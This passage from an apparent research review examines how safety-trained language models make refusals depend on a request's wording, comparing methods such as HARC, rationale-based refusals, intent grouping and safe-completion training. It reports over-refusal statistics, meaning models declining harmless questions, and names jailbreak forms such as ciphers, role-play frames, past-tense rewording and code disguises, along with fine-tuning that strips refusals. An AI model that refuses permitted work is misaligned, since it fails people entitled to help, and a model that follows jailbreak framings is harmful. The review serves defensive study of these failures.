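- harmful request: max(0, m − p<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, m − p<sub>ref</sub>)
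- harmless request: max(0, p<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, p<sub>ref</sub>)

The same losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. No term directly compares the two signals, although the method's name stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling". The signals become linked because training raises or lowers both on the same requests. After training, the two directions were much more alike in the targeted layers and those after them.

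The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals. The attack figures are averages over four kinds of attack, and the last column gives the refusal rate for harmless XSTest questions.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
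| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more of everything, while HARC made their refusals follow harm more closely. The HARC result is also some evidence that the harm direction doesn't mainly represent alarming words. Chua and colleagues extracted the direction from AdvBench and a set of ordinary chats, which differ in style as well as harm. If it had mainly represented alarming words, tying refusal to it should have increased refusals on XSTest, but they fell by more than two thirds. The comparison can't show that linking the signals caused all of the improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's.

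HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where successful attacks fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues explain that their method amplifies a harm signal the model already has, and these requests produced almost none. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal doesn't fix a failure to recognize harm. Someone who can change the weights can also break this link easily, since further training on about 160 harmful examples undid it.

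## Training experiments on where the dependence comes from

Tests on a finished model can show that its refusals follow form, but not which part of its training caused this. Released models differ in data, size and training method, and developers rarely publish their safety data. A training experiment starts several copies of one model from the same point, changes one property of the safety data in each, and compares the results. Klerings and colleagues did this when they retrained a model on more varied grammar. If two copies differ only in the wording of the refusals they were trained on, and one refuses twice as many harmless questions, the wording is the likely cause.

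A model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so these experiments have to measure over-refusal too. They also have to test forms absent from training, because the model may have learned only a longer list of suspicious forms. Most use models of about 8 billion parameters and at most a few thousand safety examples. The experiments show what can make refusal depend on form, but the cause in a commercial model may be different.

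### Refusal statements and reasons

*Refuse without Refusal* changes only the responses in the safety data. The researchers fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. A language model first rewrote each safe response as a stock refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale.

The researchers then moved the statement, removed one of the two parts, or changed how directly the rationale named the request. For a request about counterfeit money, a specific rationale is that counterfeiting is illegal, while a generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. The table shows refusal of the harmless XSTest questions and compliance with MaliciousInstruct, a public set of harmful requests. Evasive answers to harmless questions counted as refusals.

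| Safe responses in training | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Mistral 7B | Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 61% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Statement inside the rationale | 42% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 40% | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Statement only | 52% | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
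| Generic rationale only | 34% | 31% | 2% | 3% |
| Specific rationale only | 20% | 17% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the opening statement halved over-refusal in both models, and naming the requested action in the rationale lowered it further. Moving the statement to the end of the response, rather than removing it, also reduced over-refusal. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and models ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters also refused far fewer harmless questions without the statement.

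Harmful compliance increased only slightly, and the increase may be close to zero. When the judge was GPT-5.1 instead of a Llama model, no version trained on specific rationales complied with more than 2% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Average scores across six benchmarks of general ability changed by at most 1.3 points, but some individual scores fell more. Qwen scored 69% on grade-school math without the statement and 76% with it.

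Length doesn't explain the difference. The rationales were about four times as long as the statements, so the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the two nearly equal in length. Llama's over-refusal rate stayed low, at 26%. More safety data didn't remove the difference either. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama refused 84% of the harmless questions when the examples were all statements and 30% when they were all rationales.

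On four other test sets, which include harmful requests in adversarial wording, models trained on rationales alone complied about as often as models trained on both parts (20% and 21% for Llama). Dropping the statement therefore made refusal less sensitive to alarming words in harmless questions, but did not clearly make it more robust to unusual forms of harmful ones. All of these models over-refused more than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused 15% of the XSTest questions, so the simple training recipe exaggerates over-refusal.

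### Tying a stock phrase to one word

The researchers also created a shortcut deliberately. They chose five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five versions of each model, one per word, on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, a response began with a refusal statement only if the request contained that version's word, as about 51 requests did. The other responses gave only a rationale. Every response declined to help, so the word determined only how the response began.

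The models nevertheless learned to associate the word with refusal. The researchers tested them on 50 harmless requests for each word. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with the statement attached to that word complied with the fewest requests containing it, or tied for the fewest. Llama's compliance was on average 11 points lower in that version than in the four with the statement attached to another word. But some of the effect spread to other words. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word.

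The opening phrase can increase over-refusal even if it doesn't express refusal. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%. Only the safety examples had this opening, so it may have worked like a class label. The model had to begin with either the safety opening or an ordinary answer, and a prompt that shared vocabulary with the safety examples could be enough to trigger the safety opening.

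Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one reduced over-refusal from 61% to 45% in Llama but did not reduce it in Gemma. Repetition of a single phrase therefore explains only part of the over-refusal.

The same change works without training. The researchers gave base models a prompt with five demonstrations, three of them refusals of harmful requests. Llama refused 48% of the XSTest questions when those refusals contained both parts and 19% when they contained only a rationale. The number and order of the demonstrations stayed the same, so the difference came from the refusals' content, or possibly their length.

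### The first few tokens of a response

An older finding may help explain why an opening phrase has so much influence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. The predictions of the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens of a response. A standard measure of the difference at position t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

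D(t) = Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(v) log [p<sub>t</sub>(v) / q<sub>t</sub>(v)]

Here p<sub>t</sub>(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, and q<sub>t</sub>(v) is the base model's. If D(t) is large only at the start, safety training has mainly taught the model to choose a different opening, and once a harmful answer has begun, the model continues it much as the base model would.

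*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training would have this effect even when the examples contain complete refusals. A base model can already predict how a refusal usually continues, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The training loss for a token with probability p is −log p. To take invented numbers, if the base model gives a refusal opening a probability of 1% and the expected next word 90%, the losses are 4.6 and 0.1. The paper adds that the weakness extends beyond the start, because harmful text inserted later in a response can also lead the model away from refusing.

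Researchers have since found ways to extend the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages and measures how strongly each model suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard preference optimization. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment, commit to a decision, and then reply. The difference between the safety-trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, so the decision influenced the reply.

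These methods change where in the response safety training takes effect, which is separate from what the model bases its decision on. A model could assess a request at length and still rely on an alarming word. In the grammar experiments, a model trained to recover from a harmful opening remained sensitive to the form of the request.

### The format used in later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune chat models for particular tasks, which can weaken refusal even if the new data are harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that how much refusal weakens depends heavily on the text around each request. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school math problems in several formats and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. They counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm ratings.

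| Format during fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, same format | Harmful compliance, chat markers and safety prompt | Math accuracy, same format | Math accuracy, chat markers and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat markers only | 11.0% | 1.1% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| Chat markers and Alpaca instructions | 46.4% | 1.0% | 33.1% | 21.8% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 18.1% | 18.1% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

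The safety prompt tells the model to be helpful and safe. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no harmful answers with this prompt. Afterwards, it gave them to about 1% of requests if fine-tuning hadn't included the prompt, and 18% if the prompt had accompanied the math problems. The model in the last row gave fewer harmful answers without the safety prompt (6.8%). The prompt's association with compliance during fine-tuning can explain that result, but its instructions can't.

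Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. This preserved most of the refusals but lowered math accuracy by 3 points in one case and 11 in another. The experiment shows that a model can learn to comply in one familiar context while still refusing the same requests in another. It doesn't isolate the effect of form, because the formats differ in wording as well as layout.

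They also tried adding examples of refusals to the math data. Compliance with harmful requests in a similar style fell almost to zero. But it remained high on 100 prompts that combined math problems with harmful requests, although the original model had refused nearly all of these. Later studies of model internals, including those by Leong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, found that the template's closing markers carry information about the decision to refuse, which may explain why the format matters.

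### Grouping requests by intent

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the same request in many forms. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca and put each into the same seven kinds of frame, such as an academic project, a novel or a role for the assistant to play. Each frame occurred with both harmful and harmless requests, so the frame alone didn't determine the right response. The model learned to restate the plain request and then give its original response to it.

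Their main method for avoiding over-refusal adds a penalty for inconsistency. For each version i of a request, let s<sub>i</sub> be the model's score for its most likely refusal opening minus its score for its most likely answer opening. With three versions per training step and an average score of s̄, the penalty is proportional to:

- harmful request: (1/3) Σ<sub>i</sub> (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)² + max(0, m − s̄)
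- harmless request: (1/3) Σ<sub>i</sub> (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)² + max(0, m + s̄)

The squared term trains the model to treat all versions of a request alike. The other term pushes the average toward refusal for harmful requests and toward an answer for harmless ones, until the average passes a margin m. Together, the two terms roughly express the working definition of semantic understanding as a training objective.

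The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, in five altered forms: a simple cipher, slang, technical terms and two kinds of persuasion. The second column of results leaves out the cipher.

| Training | Altered harmful requests refused | Without the cipher | OR-Bench over-refusal | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 25% | 26% | 11% |
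| Intent groups | 64% | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| Intent groups, then plain harmless requests | 64% | 57% | 56% | 21% |
| Intent groups with consistency penalty | 47% | 34% | 17% | 16% |

The consistency penalty looks like the best compromise, but about 70% of its gain on harmful requests comes from the cipher, and that part depends on the judge. A Qwen judge model counted 10% of the original model's responses to enciphered requests as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 98%, possibly because the model failed to decode the text and the two judges classified its useless answers differently. With GPT-4o as the judge, the overall gain shrinks from 25 points to 11.

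The reduction in over-refusal is also limited. It appeared on OR-Bench but not on XSTest, where refusals rose by 6 points. In Llama and Mistral models trained on the same harmful requests, OR-Bench refusals rose by 8 and 12 points, respectively. General knowledge scores stayed within 2 points of the original in every setting, but math scores fell by 5 to 6 points in Qwen and Llama.

Wu and colleagues tested 15 kinds of attack that were absent from training. Across three models, the average success rate of these attacks fell from 47% to 12% with the consistency penalty and to 10% with the two-stage method. Some of the attacks involve role-play and so resemble the training frames. Past-tense rewording resembles those frames much less, but its success rate also fell with the consistency penalty, from 29% to 11.5% in Qwen, from 16.5% to 4% in Llama and from 32% to 25.5% in Mistral.

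Refusal clearly transferred to new forms, but the experiment doesn't show that the intent groups were responsible. The researchers ran these attacks only on the original models and models trained with the two final methods, not on a model with ordinary refusal training. They also didn't test harmless requests inside the frames, which would have shown whether the model had stopped treating a frame as a reason to refuse. Adding frames to the harmless training data did not reduce over-refusal on the plain but alarming-sounding requests in OR-Bench.

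The order of the training stages had a large effect. After two-stage training in the original order, the model refused 64% of the altered harmful requests. With the stages reversed, it refused 22%, no more than before training. The original first stage, which came last in the reversed order, had produced 64% refusal when used alone, so its data can't explain the failure. The researchers trained with one random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

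Related work tests new forms less thoroughly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the direct one. The 100 test requests are new, but they use the same kind of disguise as the training requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-refusal by suppressing the harmless phrases that models associate with refusal. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) varies the form by changing the language, and finds that multilingual safety data can improve safety without lowering general performance.

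### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Developers can also train a model to reason about a request before deciding how to respond. OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A reasoning model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developers then remove the policy from the input and train on the request, reasoning and answer, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. After that, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

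A written policy describes what kinds of help are unacceptable, so reasoning about it should lead the model to attend to meaning. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) notes that the method reportedly reduces both successful attacks and unjustified refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the remaining unsafe behavior to the base model.

The reasoning itself can also depend on a single word. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how STAR-1, a model trained to reason over policies, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The paper's own model, trained to assess harm directly, answered the request. The researchers selected this single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

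*Safety is Not Only About Refusal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RATIONAL, which trains a model to reason about safety before responding. This training can greatly increase over-refusal. When Wu and colleagues applied RATIONAL to Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of the altered harmful requests rose from 22% to 59%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 26% to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal rose from 31% to 53% on OR-Bench but fell from 14% to 11% on XSTest.

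Training a model to identify what the user wants may have fewer side effects. *Mitigating Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to state the intent of a request before answering. It reports that the models identified hidden harmful intent in attacks, refused fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words, and lost no general ability. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned to restate plain harmless requests refused 53% of the OR-Bench requests, compared with 73% for a model trained on harmless examples without restatements. The 53% rate is still twice the original model's, and the two trained models also saw different numbers of harmless examples.

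*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains models to reproduce the responses they give when they can see a policy. This reduced successful attacks on AdvBench to zero in three models, and models trained this way answered more of the harmless XSTest questions than models trained with other methods. But AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so a perfect score there is little evidence of how the models handle harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

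### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to either refuse or comply has to choose one even when the user's purpose is unclear. Yuan and colleagues show that small changes in wording can change that choice. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a request for the same details that sounded slightly more suspicious.

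Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards a model according to its answer. A safety score s is 1 if the answer follows the policy and 0 if it clearly breaks it, with intermediate values for minor violations. A helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general safety advice scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the advice. If two wordings ask for the same dangerous details, the detailed answer gets a low reward for both, which in principle removes one reason for the model to treat the two wordings differently.

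OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe completions was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also slightly more helpful on harmless and unclear requests, and much more helpful on malicious ones, where it offered safe alternatives. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities, though Yuan and colleagues judge the additional failures to be mostly less severe.

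Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also did better than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The ChatGPT requests were varied, but the study did not systematically reword the same request, so it doesn't measure how much the answers still depend on form. Refusal rates would be a poor measure for such a model, because it may decline one wording and answer another with harmless general advice. A better test would give both kinds of model several wordings of each request and compare how much dangerous detail the answers contain.
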